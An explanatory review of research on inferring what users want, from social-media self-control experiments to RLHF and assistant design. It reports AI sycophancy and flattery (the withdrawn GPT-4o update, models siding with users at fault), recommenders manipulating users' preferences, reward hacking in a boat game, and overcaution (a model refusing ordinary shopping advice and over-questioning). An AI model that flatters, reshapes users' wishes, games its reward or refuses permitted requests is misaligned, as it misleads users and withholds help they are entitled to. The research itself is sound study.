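If the index follows a bell curve, 0.060 means about a 52 per cent chance that a random person from the long break felt better than a random person from the short one. The average psychological intervention has more than four times the effect. The result is hard to interpret, partly because the experiment mainly compares one app with another. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other phone apps, and people who left Facebook spent most of it that way. The experiment also included only people willing to leave for $25 a week, who probably valued the platforms less than other users did.

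*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports another experiment, which was more like the midnight block. In 2020, about 2,000 American adults installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also use it to set a daily limit for each. A new limit took effect the next day, and a user who reached it usually couldn't lift it on the spot. Nobody paid this group to set limits, yet 89 per cent did. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 per cent, over twelve weeks, and on average its members would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for another three weeks.

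For three weeks, other participants earned $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, and six weeks after the payments stopped they still used these apps 12 minutes a day less than unpaid participants. This suggests that part of their earlier use was habit.

Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results and estimate that self-control problems cause 31 per cent of social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The figure covers only the apps they measured. It is also an average, and the problem accounted for less than 10 minutes a day for 22 per cent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 per cent. A rule that cut everyone's use by 48 minutes a day would deprive many people of time they wanted and do too little for the heaviest users. Mill raised the same problem with his example of boots that are not made to measure.

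The participants had answered Facebook advertisements, and the researchers guided them through choosing their limits, so simply adding the feature to a phone would probably achieve less. But the estimate rises when Allcott and colleagues adjust the sample to resemble the American population, and short videos have become far more popular since 2020.

The 31 per cent figure compares people's use with what they would choose in advance, which makes the noon user's preference the standard. On a night when the user's sister is in labour, the extra scrolling counts as a failure of self-control only if the model misclassifies new information as temptation. Participants' well-being, a separate check, rose only slightly, by 0.09 standard deviations among those who earned money for cutting down and by 0.04 among those who could set limits, though the second rise might be due to chance. Most of the gain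 came from better concentration, with no clear change in happiness or life satisfaction. The evidence that people use these apps more than they plan to is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this makes them unhappy.

In the original paper, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song add that people seem partly unaware of their self-control problems. If so, some users underestimate the harm of opening an app, as the gym members underestimated what their contracts would cost them. But people can use something too much and still gain from it. In their 2026 account, they put the cost of overuse at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform brings its American users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

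### Users who would prefer that nobody used it

Estimates of a platform's benefits usually start from how much people would need to be paid to give it up while everyone else stays. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues asked over 1,000 American college students this question in *Product market traps in social media* (2026), then asked what they would pay or accept if other students left too. They told the students that some offers might become real, which gave the students a reason to answer honestly.

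| Average for current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they need to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they need to leave if the researchers ask others on campus to leave too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would *pay* for all participants on campus to leave, including themselves | $24 | $6 |

The average TikTok user would pay $24 to be rid of the app if the others gave it up too. By this measure, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would be better off if their campus did without the platform. An observer who saw only the first row would conclude instead that TikTok is worth $55 to its average user. Among people who kept using a platform they wished did not exist, 76 per cent of those on Instagram and 40 per cent of those on TikTok gave fear of missing out as the main reason.

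Bursztyn and colleagues also asked students whether they would prefer a world without the platform. Each student's answer closely tracked what that student would pay for everyone to leave, which supports the figures in the table. The overall shares are harder to explain, because 57 per cent of Instagram users said yes but only 33 per cent of TikTok users did, even though a larger share of TikTok users would pay for everyone to leave. A month's break with friends differs from a world in which the app never existed, so both answers could be sincere. Students may also care more than older people about what their friends are doing online. Only 5 per cent wanted a world without the Maps app, so the students were not simply hostile to technology.

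These students may all be right about their interests. A student who leaves Instagram while others stay may miss invitations, so she can sensibly keep using it and also wish that nobody had joined. It would be a mistake to infer from her daily use that Instagram is good for her. Mill discussed a similar case in the *Principles*, in which factory workers would all gain from a nine-hour day, but each has to work ten hours as long as the others do. He thought a law might then be needed to give effect to the workers' judgment, which he distinguished from overruling it. The argument is weaker for TikTok, because a campus ban would overrule the 40 per cent of users who don't want to be rid of it.

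### One choice, several explanations

Computer scientists have studied how to work out goals from behaviour since 2000, when Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer gives each outcome a score, called a reward, and the software learns to behave in ways that earn a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward from someone's behaviour. It is useful for tasks such as driving, where people can show what they want more easily than write it down.

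To infer what people want from what they do, the software needs an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. Early methods assumed that people choose the best action available. Later methods often assume that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose better options more often but sometimes make mistakes. In the standard version, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value.

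Suppose the phone user lifts the midnight block on 80 nights out of 100. On the noisy assumption, the user must value scrolling more than sleep by ln(80/20), or about 1.4 units. Now suppose that temptation at midnight adds 2 units to scrolling without making it any better for the user. The true difference is then 1.4 − 2, or −0.6, so sleep is worth more. Both accounts predict exactly 80 nights out of 100, but they imply different preferences.

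Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is completely general. They separate a person's reward from their planner, which is whatever turns the reward into actions, including all the person's biases. The following three pairs of reward and planner all fit a user who has only two options and always lifts the block.

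| What the user wants | How the user chooses | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| To scroll | Does what they want | Lifts the block |
| To sleep | Does the opposite of what they want | Lifts the block |
| Nothing in particular | Lifts the block whatever they want | Lifts the block |

Any goal fits any behaviour if we can assume anything about how the person turns goals into actions. Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann show that this holds even when the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

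When theories fit the evidence equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and argue that the rule fails here. Reversing both the goal and the planner takes only a couple of minus signs, so the theory that the user wants to sleep but does the opposite is about as simple as the theory that the user wants to scroll and does so. A realistic account, in which the user wants both rest and company, gives in when tired and forgets what mornings are like, is more complicated than any row of the table, so a preference for simplicity would count against it. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, a term with no agreed definition, but it would take a rather contrived language to make the rule work.

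The proof also applies to asking users what they want, because speaking is behaviour too. Someone who sets the blocker at noon may want to sleep, or may want to scroll and always ask for the opposite of what they want. We reject the second possibility because we assume that people mostly mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and hold that designers have to supply them because no amount of observation can establish them. Kleinberg and colleagues supplied one when they equated the user's benefit with that of the reflective self.

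This is less of an obstacle in ordinary life than it sounds, because people share many of these assumptions. That is how a friend can tell that a man reaching for bleach wants water. Shared assumptions don't settle cases like Nadia's, where thoughtful people disagree about whether the January saver or the June holidaymaker is mistaken. A designer who builds one answer into software makes that choice for every user, and most users will never know that a choice was made.

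### When the system changes the wish

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her a burger. Odysseus's sailors only had to decide which of his orders to follow, but the assistant may also influence what Alice wants. If the company has trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would then end up content with her burgers, an outcome that would have appalled her when she gave the first instruction.

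In Carroll and colleagues' simplest example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories and rates being shown one at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and from then on he rates each at +100. Over ten days of conspiracy videos, his ratings at the time of viewing add up to −100 + 900, or 800. If showing him nothing scores zero, a system that maximises this total will convert him whenever it plans more than two steps ahead, even if nobody at the company intends it. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning on clicks and other engagement have an objective much like this one.

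The same ten days score −1,000 when judged by Bob's original preferences, so counting only those would solve the problem in his case. But if he had already been a conspiracy theorist when he first used the system, it would keep showing him conspiracy theories so that he stayed one. Carroll and colleagues also imagine Charlie, who at first approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A therapy chatbot that served Charlie's initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

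Making a system short-sighted helps in Bob's case, because a system that counts only his reaction to the next video never incurs the −100. But a short horizon can create other incentives to influence people. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose preferences count, and find that each either rewards influence that seems wrong or is so cautious that following it would often mean doing nothing.

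The search fails partly because Bob's numbers also fit cases we approve of. A child may hate her first piano lessons and later be glad she had them. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story while keeping the mathematics can make the influence seem desirable. Mill's exception for education relied on this possibility, but he left adults free to refuse what the state offered. Bob can't refuse, because he never learns that anyone is offering to change his mind.

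The argument about Bob is theoretical, and evidence that real feeds change their users' opinions is mixed. Earlier experiments that switched off the ranking on Facebook and Instagram found no political effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly gave active American users of X (formerly Twitter) either a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one increased their engagement and made their political opinions more conservative. But this shift may have been a side effect of showing posts that get reactions. Confirming the worry about Bob would require showing that a system influences people *because* their new preferences are easier to satisfy.

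Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that designers should stop treating preferences as fixed targets and govern how systems change them. They want changes that people endorse on reflection, based on good evidence and free of manipulation. This is a sensible aim, since any feed influences its users, just as any cafeteria layout influences customers. But endorsement alone would be a poor test, because the converted Bob endorses his conversion. Ten made the same point about schools that shape the values their pupils later use to judge them. Most of the protection therefore has to come from the ban on manipulation, and someone has to decide what counts as manipulation before the system runs.

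### Does detailed data make an outsider a better judge?

Mill argued that outsiders must rely on general presumptions because they do not know the particulars of a person's life. A company can now collect those particulars. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that infers people's motives from chat logs or screen recordings. A language model first records plain observations, for example that a user named Amy asked for a more theoretical draft of her paper and then rejected it as pretentious. It groups observations that seem to share a motive or to conflict, and suggests an explanation for each group. It then repeats the process on the explanations to find patterns that last for days.

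In 174 ratings on a scale from −3 to 3, the system's conclusions scored higher for depth than those of an existing method (1.17 compared with −0.37) but lower for accuracy (1.30 compared with 1.72). Zhao and colleagues also let an AI agent watch 12 people's computers for at least four days and then propose tasks it could do for them. When the agent used inferred motives, its proposals met people's underlying needs significantly better and were no less useful right away.

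These are small tests, but they weaken Mill's premise that people know their own circumstances best. A system with access to a student's calendar, her overdue assignments and her messages agreeing to help with other projects has more information about her situation than most friends would, and may detect that she takes on too much before she notices it herself. Friends had already proved about as accurate as students themselves at estimating how the students spent their days.

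Motives are harder to verify. The usual check is to ask the person, but people are unreliable about their own motives. Many of the Swedish volunteers who received the wrong photograph explained why they had chosen it, and they might just as readily have accepted a well-written account of their motives from a machine. Zhao and colleagues illustrate what they mean by depth with Amy, who prefers a certain writing program because it reinforces her identity as a "serious" academic. This explanation may be true, but it would sound true of many academics, so it may be another general presumption in a more personal form.

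Detailed knowledge of a person also doesn't make an outsider care about them. Mill's argument had a premise about concern as well as one about knowledge, and the companies with the most data on people's habits often earn more when people use their products more. In March 2026, according to Allcott and colleagues, an American court found Meta and Google liable for deliberately designing addictive platforms. Such a company could know every detail of the phone user's evenings and still judge the user's interests worse than a careless friend would, because it would be trying to increase use rather than work out what is good for the user.

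Even a disinterested system would have to do more than predict the user's choices to improve on them. Suppose the phone user makes the better choice on 60 nights out of 100, and a system predicts the choice correctly 95 per cent of the time and acts on its prediction. If its errors are unrelated to the user's, it matches 57 of the 60 good choices and avoids 2 of the 40 bad ones by accident, so it makes the better choice on 59 nights. With perfect prediction it would do so on exactly 60, because it would repeat all the user's mistakes.

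The same limit applies in medicine. A model that predicted treatment wishes better than relatives do would help when a patient can't speak. But if a patient would refuse an operation because she thinks it is far more dangerous than it is, a perfectly accurate model would predict that refusal. She might accept if she knew the actual risk, but a record of her past choices will not reveal that unless it also shows what she believed when she made them.

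To do better than 60, the system managing the phone would have to recognise some of the nights when the user is about to choose badly, and act against its prediction on those nights. Recordings of what the user does at midnight contain little evidence about which nights these are, though what the user says the next morning might contain more.

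## Assistants trained on what users approve, 2022 to now

People tell an AI assistant such as ChatGPT what they want in their own words, so its makers have less need to guess their wishes from clicks and viewing time. But the makers still need a way to decide which answers are good. Since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, companies have relied heavily on approval from raters who compare answers and from users who give an answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Mill might have liked this, since it lets the people an assistant serves judge how well it serves them.

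### From comparisons to a trained assistant

Suppose the phone user asks an assistant at midnight whether to lift the block. Answer A tells them that they have had a hard day and deserve some fun. Answer B reminds them that they asked for the block at noon, and asks whether anything has changed. A company trains its assistant to give one kind of answer rather than the other roughly as follows:

1. It starts with a language model that has learned to predict text, and trains the model to imitate good answers that people or other models have written.
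2. The model produces several answers to the same question, and raters say which of two they prefer.
3. The company uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score.
4. The first model answers many more questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the company adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The reward model's scores have to fit the raters' choices. Companies commonly use the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

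P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If answers A and B have equal scores, each has a 50 per cent chance of being chosen. If A's score is higher by 1, its chance is about 73 per cent. The formula treats raters as noisily rational, so a higher score means only that raters tend to choose that answer. If A is the flattering answer and raters choose it 60 per cent of the time, its score is higher than B's by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

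Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how such a gap changes the model's answers in the last step of training. RLHF, short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for this kind of training. In an idealised version, training multiplies each answer's original chance by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how strongly the company favours a high score over keeping the model close to its original behaviour. The table assumes the model was initially equally likely to give either answer.

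| Strength of training (β) | Chance of the flattering answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 60% |
| 5 | 88% |
| 10 | 98% |

Raters chose flattery 60 per cent of the time. The assistant flatters the user at that same rate at a strength of 1, and almost always at a strength of 10.

Encouraging every user can be reasonable when an assistant can't tell which ones would benefit. If 60 users in 100 are better off with encouragement, encouraging everybody suits 60 of them, while encouraging 60 at random gives only about 52 the response that suits them. An assistant that encourages everybody resembles Mill's law that gives everybody the option most people need, and it fails the same minority every time. But the comparisons show only that raters chose encouragement, not that it is good for anyone.

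The effect of training also depends on how often the model flattered users beforehand. If the rate was 1 per cent, training at a strength of 5 raises it only to 7 per cent. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a model which is confident of its answer, whatever the user believes, has little room to become more sycophantic.

Training may still make flattery more common when raters dislike its crudest form. Suppose a model flatters the user half the time, in ten equally likely ways. Raters choose nine of them over the honest answer 60 per cent of the time, but choose the tenth, which gushes, only 1 per cent of the time. On average, flattery scores slightly lower than honesty. Yet training at a strength of 1 nearly eliminates the gushing answer and makes the other nine more common, raising the total chance of flattery from 50 to 57 per cent.

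Shapira and colleagues tested how often actual reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions and added a false belief to each, as if the user held it. They then collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large batches, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the rest. So reward models trained on human comparisons often score true answers higher, at least when the question has a known answer.

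Shapira and colleagues propose penalising answers that agree with a mistaken user, by just enough to stop training from increasing agreement. In the midnight block example, the penalty would be 0.41. But the method requires software that can recognise when the user is mistaken, and it is disputed whether the user is mistaken about the block.

They also conjecture that people reward agreement more when rating answers to their own questions, because they may believe the mistaken claim in the question. If so, the person whose interests are at stake is in one respect a worse judge of the answer than a stranger.

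### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished the release on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late that Sunday and started restoring the previous version the next day.

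OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It didn't establish how much the ratings contributed, and it suspected that changes to the model's memory and its use of recent data also played a part. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

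Before the release, the new version did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, and it released the version on the strength of the users' reaction. But it measured that reaction partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had also used such ratings in training. A model that has learned to earn approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, whether or not it has become more useful.

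A few outsiders judged the product better than its users did, but this is only one case, and OpenAI doesn't say in its account how often testers' hunches had been wrong. Users' approval helped to cause the problem, but their feedback may also have helped to expose it, since it was among the things the company monitored over the weekend before deciding that the update had failed.

### Three reasons for a thumbs-up

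A user may rate an answer highly because it helped them, pleased them or changed what they wanted. Suppose the phone user gets answer A, lifts the block and gives the answer a thumbs-up. If the user's sister was in labour that night, the answer helped. If the user enjoyed being told they deserved some fun but felt dreadful the next day, it merely pleased them. If the assistant has spent a month persuading them that only dull people go to bed early, they may still approve the next morning because they no longer want what they wanted at noon.

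| Why the user gave a high rating | View before the conversation | Rating straight afterwards | Rating after seeing the effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer helped | Would approve | High | High |
| It pleased them | Would object | High | Low |
| It changed what they wanted | Would object | High | High |

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. Asking people to rate answers later should help identify many that merely pleased them at the time. It would not reveal a change in what people want, because a user converted to conspiracy theories would still rate the answers that persuaded them highly.

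### Advice about quarrels and money

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose posts in which forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models took the poster's side in 51 per cent of cases, though seldom crudely. In an example from Stanford University (2026), a user had pretended to a girlfriend for two years to be unemployed, and the model attributed this to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

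Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of the forum's conflicts and read a reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right, on a seven-point scale, than those who talked to a critical version. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet they rated the flattering version's answers about 9 per cent higher and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent higher. Participants often described flattering versions as "objective" or "fair".

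The ratings are weaker evidence against users' judgment than they look, because of how the chatbots were set up. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint that they told one chatbot to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and unjustified. The critical chatbot therefore condemned users whether or not they had behaved well, and some users were right to rate it lower. The imagined conflicts are better evidence, because the forum's users had already decided that the person was at fault. Participants still gave higher ratings to the reply in which the chatbot sided with them, and felt more in the right after reading it.

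Even so, an apology can be morally right without benefiting the person who makes it. Whether the flattery was bad for these people depends partly on how much they valued the relationship, and the experiments didn't follow the relationship afterwards. The comparison with the forum is also open to question. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a reply to a critic, Cheng and colleagues accept that the right human comparison depends on whether people want an assistant to act as an adviser, an editor or a neutral outsider. They compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel, but a close friend might take the user's side more often or be blunter.

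*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who had consulted an assistant with people who had not. Each of 1,510 Americans made ten decisions from a set of thirty, such as how much to save, how much to give a stranger or how much tax somebody owed. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then either decided alone or first spent a few minutes with an assistant, which was either an ordinary one or one instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning.

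The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning. But the other 38 per cent did not, and people who used it after leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the assistant to push people further apart.

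In tasks with a correct answer, such as working out the tax, the ordinary assistant improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. In other tasks, bringing people's choices closer together is less clearly an improvement. If one person has urgent bills and another has money to spare, both may have been right to save different amounts. An assistant that draws them together could be applying the same general presumption to both, as Mill expected outsiders to do. Participants grew more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but flattery can also have that effect.

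Conlon and Schwardmann also found that people rated the more sycophantic assistant as less useful and less enjoyable, and were somewhat less keen to use it again. In the experiments on quarrels, people had rated approval above condemnation, whereas here they rated an ordinary amount of agreement above a larger amount. Both results make sense if people like agreement only up to a point, which existing products may already have reached. When Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their study to 102 other models from 17 companies, they found a similar average level of sycophancy and no rise over time. This is reassuring about the future, but it doesn't show that the present level is good for users.

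Researchers who measure sycophancy in newer models have to account for answers that change for other reasons. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tests eleven models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, with pairs of conversations that differ only in what the user says at one point. Suppose a model abandons a correct answer in 30 of 100 conversations when the user disputes it, and in 20 of 100 when the user makes a neutral remark instead. Only the difference of 10 is evidence of sycophancy, but a test without the neutral version would count all 30.

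### Approval at the time and regret later

These experiments lasted minutes. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used software to analyse 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both worked at Anthropic. The paper defines people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

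This definition uses the person's own values as its standard, so it is closer to the idea of an informed preference than to an objective list of goods. Sensible deference doesn't count as disempowerment, as when a patient trusts a good doctor or someone asks an assistant for advice that fits what they care about. Because a transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, such as when an assistant confirms a delusion or a user hands over every decision about a relationship.

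Only about 8 conversations in 10,000 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, and the figures for value judgments and actions were lower. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had a moderate or severe potential for some kind of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Assistants that risked distorting beliefs usually did so by agreeing with what the user already thought, and rarely by making something up.

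To find out how users felt at the time, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation, whether the potential disempowerment concerned beliefs, value judgments or actions. But the ratings cover whole conversations, so a person in a crisis may have approved of comfort or practical help that came with the bad advice.

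Some users later said they regretted what they had done. In one group of about 50 cases, people sent messages the assistant had drafted or coached them on, often to partners or relatives. Many then wrote things like "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. Where the transcripts showed that users had acted against their values, ratings were well below average, partly because regret was one of the signs the researchers looked for. But where users had adopted false beliefs, ratings were above average. Most who had acted on such beliefs still held them.

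This difference fits Mill's reasons for trusting present experience. Someone who sends a cruel message on an assistant's advice may get an angry reply within the hour, learn that the advice was bad, and rate such advice more accurately later. Someone who has come to believe that their relatives are spying on them may take everything the relatives do as further proof, and may keep giving high ratings however badly things go.

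In the analysis, about 2 conversations in 10,000 showed signs that a user had actually acted against their values, and about 5 in 10,000 showed signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief. The analysis probably misses most regret, because it could detect regret only when the user expressed it in the same conversation. People who end a marriage on an assistant's advice may take years to regret it, and they are unlikely to return to the old chat to say so.

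A company can limit how far such ratings influence its model. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, then used one of Anthropic's reward models to choose the best of up to 32 answers to each. The reward model's training was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing by its scores did not clearly increase or reduce the share of disempowering answers, so it neither reproduced nor corrected the pattern in users' ratings.

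### What a thumbs-down can catch

An assistant that never deferred to its users would fail them in other ways. In *Adaptive Capitulation*, Lee (2026) wrote three short scripts about a distressed thirty-year-old who feels looked down on. In the last message, the person asks which luxury item would make them look impressive, where to meet someone famous to date, or how to lose weight, perhaps with drugs and surgery. Lee ran each script 100 times on each of three models.

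| Model | Said that this would not cure the distress | Helped the user pursue it as a solution anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 | 93% | 0% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94% | 91% |
| Grok 4.1 | 96% | 99% |

Lee uses the term "adaptive capitulation" for a model sympathising with the user about an unkind world and then giving the advice it has just discouraged. The figures are less reliable than you might expect from 900 sessions, because Lee used settings that make a model answer the same script in much the same way each time. The study also had no real users, so it can't show which answers would have helped anyone. A person can be unhappy and also want a handbag. Lee recommends that a model accept the user's goal but add one remark suggesting another source of the distress, and GPT's typical answer was already fairly close to that.

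Lee also describes the harms of being too protective, including lost trust and unhelpful answers for people who are struggling but still entitled to information. Claude gave no shopping advice to the user who asked about a handbag, and asked roughly four questions in each reply. Someone who has already talked the matter over with a friend may find this maddening, while the developers may see only kindness and caution in the same reply.

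The best argument for listening to ratings is that users know what they were trying to do, whether they had already heard a warning and whether the answer helped, while developers mostly have to guess. Like the students in Grossmann's experiment, developers may also lean towards caution, since people are more likely to blame them for a harmful answer than for a useless one. A thumbs-down on a useless answer works against that tendency. While explaining how ratings had misled it, OpenAI still said that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

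People also notice some failures more easily than others. Someone who asks how to lose weight and gets a lecture knows at once that their question wasn't answered, but they may not realize that a flattering answer is wrong. Ratings should therefore be most reliable for refusals and lectures, and least reliable for answers that agree with the user. Even so, ratings are only evidence of what the user wanted. A person who is refused appetite suppressants may press thumbs-down whether or not the drugs would have been safe for them.

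## Rules for following, questioning or declining a user's wish, 2020 to now

Developers can learn roughly what users wanted from ratings, but they still have to decide what an assistant should do when a user's wish may be bad for that user. Suppose the phone user replaces the simple blocker with an assistant that controls the block. If the user asks it at midnight to lift the block, it can do so, ask a question or refuse. Since 2020, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed general rules for such cases, and developers have published their own.

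### Six things an assistant could serve

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, distinguished six goals that designers could give an AI system. He mainly considers one person directing one system, so his list fits the phone user well. The table applies the list to the midnight request.

| What the assistant serves | What it does at midnight | An objection |
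|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Lifts the block | People word instructions badly or give conflicting ones |
| Expressed intentions | Works out what the user means to do and helps with that | People can intend things that harm them |
| Revealed preferences | Lifts the block if the user usually stays up | Habit and addiction affect behaviour too |
| Informed preferences | Does what the user would want if rational and informed | Someone has to decide how to correct the user's wishes |
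| Interests | Keeps the block if sleep is better for the user | The user may have a right to a late night |
| Values | Does what it morally ought to do | People disagree about what that is |

Gabriel illustrates the danger of literal obedience with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. More recently, researchers trained software to score points in a boat-racing game, and it circled endlessly collecting points without finishing the race. An assistant that understands the user's intentions avoids such mistakes. If the user wants the block lifted to read the family's news, it could open only the family chat. But understanding intentions doesn't help when the user clearly intends to keep scrolling until two.

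Gabriel also points out that behaviour reveals little about what people want in situations they rarely face, such as emergencies. A record of three hundred ordinary nights won't show what the user wants on the night their sister goes into labour.

Like Harsanyi, Gabriel recognises that informed people can still want something harmful, and concludes that designers may need to set further limits on what a system does. His conclusion is convincing when the harm falls on others. But if a user knows exactly how they will feel tomorrow and still wants to stay up, Mill would say that the assistant has no right to stop them.

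Gabriel sees much merit in serving people's interests. He thinks disagreement about well-being is fairly narrow, since most people accept that health, education, relationships and autonomy matter, and a system that served people's interests would not help them harm themselves. His objections mostly concern other people. Stealing may be in my interest, for example, but an assistant shouldn't help me steal. In the midnight case nobody else is affected, so the more serious objection is that the user has a right to decide. Agreeing that health and relationships both matter also doesn't settle what an assistant should do when the user may be giving up sleep for friendship, or friendship for sleep.

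Gabriel prefers to align systems with moral principles, partly because a principle can combine several of these goals, and he cites Mill's rule as an example. Since people disagree about morality, he looks for a fair way to choose principles rather than the true moral theory. Fairness is a good reason to accept a rule about how an assistant treats other people, but a weaker reason for a user to accept a rule about their own bedtime, because even a fair vote could give everyone the bedtime that suits the majority.

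### The standards of a good assistant

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the goal of alignment and argues that it is unclear what matching a person's preferences would mean once those preferences change or conflict. It proposes that a tool with a narrow job should instead meet the standards of that job, and a general assistant those of a good assistant. Everyone with a stake in these standards should help to negotiate them.

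A good bartender serves a customer who wants a third drink but not one who can't stand up, and can tell the difference without a theory of the customer's well-being. Similarly, a good blocking app keeps blocking when the user asks it to stop, because people install such apps to be stopped, while a good general assistant mostly does what the user asks. The same user could therefore get different answers from the two products on the same night. This seems right if the user knew what each product was for when choosing it.

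Nobody has settled what a good general assistant does. Some people want a valet, others a coach or a frank friend, and each would respond differently to the same request. People with these different preferences might negotiate a compromise, but those with unusual lives, whom Mill particularly wanted to protect, would have little influence on it.

One possible standard is to let the user choose the goal, as Sunstein's satellite navigation device lets the driver choose the destination. That standard is hard to apply to the phone user, who stated one goal at noon and a different one at midnight.

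In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 research papers on aligning AI with values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences as a stand-in. The emphasis on preferences isn't surprising, because they drew their sample from papers citing four influential works on training models with human feedback. The finding may not describe the whole field, but it matters because companies have relied on the same kind of training.

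Preferences also leave out people's reasons, such as whether someone puts a career first out of ambition or under pressure. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes "thick models of value", which would record why people care about things and separate lasting values from fads and addictions. In one of the paper's examples, an assistant helping with someone's health infers that the person wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life. Such a model would be useful at midnight if it recorded that the user cares about keeping up with family and regards most other scrolling as a lapse.

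Edelman and colleagues separate values from other wants by appealing to what "most people would recognize as legitimate values". This works well for love and responsibility, but less well for someone whose main purpose in life looks to most people like a fad. An assistant might treat that person's deepest commitment as an addiction. Edelman and colleagues also describe such models as "still mostly theoretical".

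London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, use Sen and Nussbaum's work on capabilities to define what counts as helping someone. They measure a person's freedom by the range of ways of living actually open to them, given their resources, abilities and society. A house with stairs, for example, is safe shelter for someone with strong legs but may not be for the same person at eighty-five. On this account, a blocker the user can switch on adds an option, while a block the phone maker imposes takes one away.

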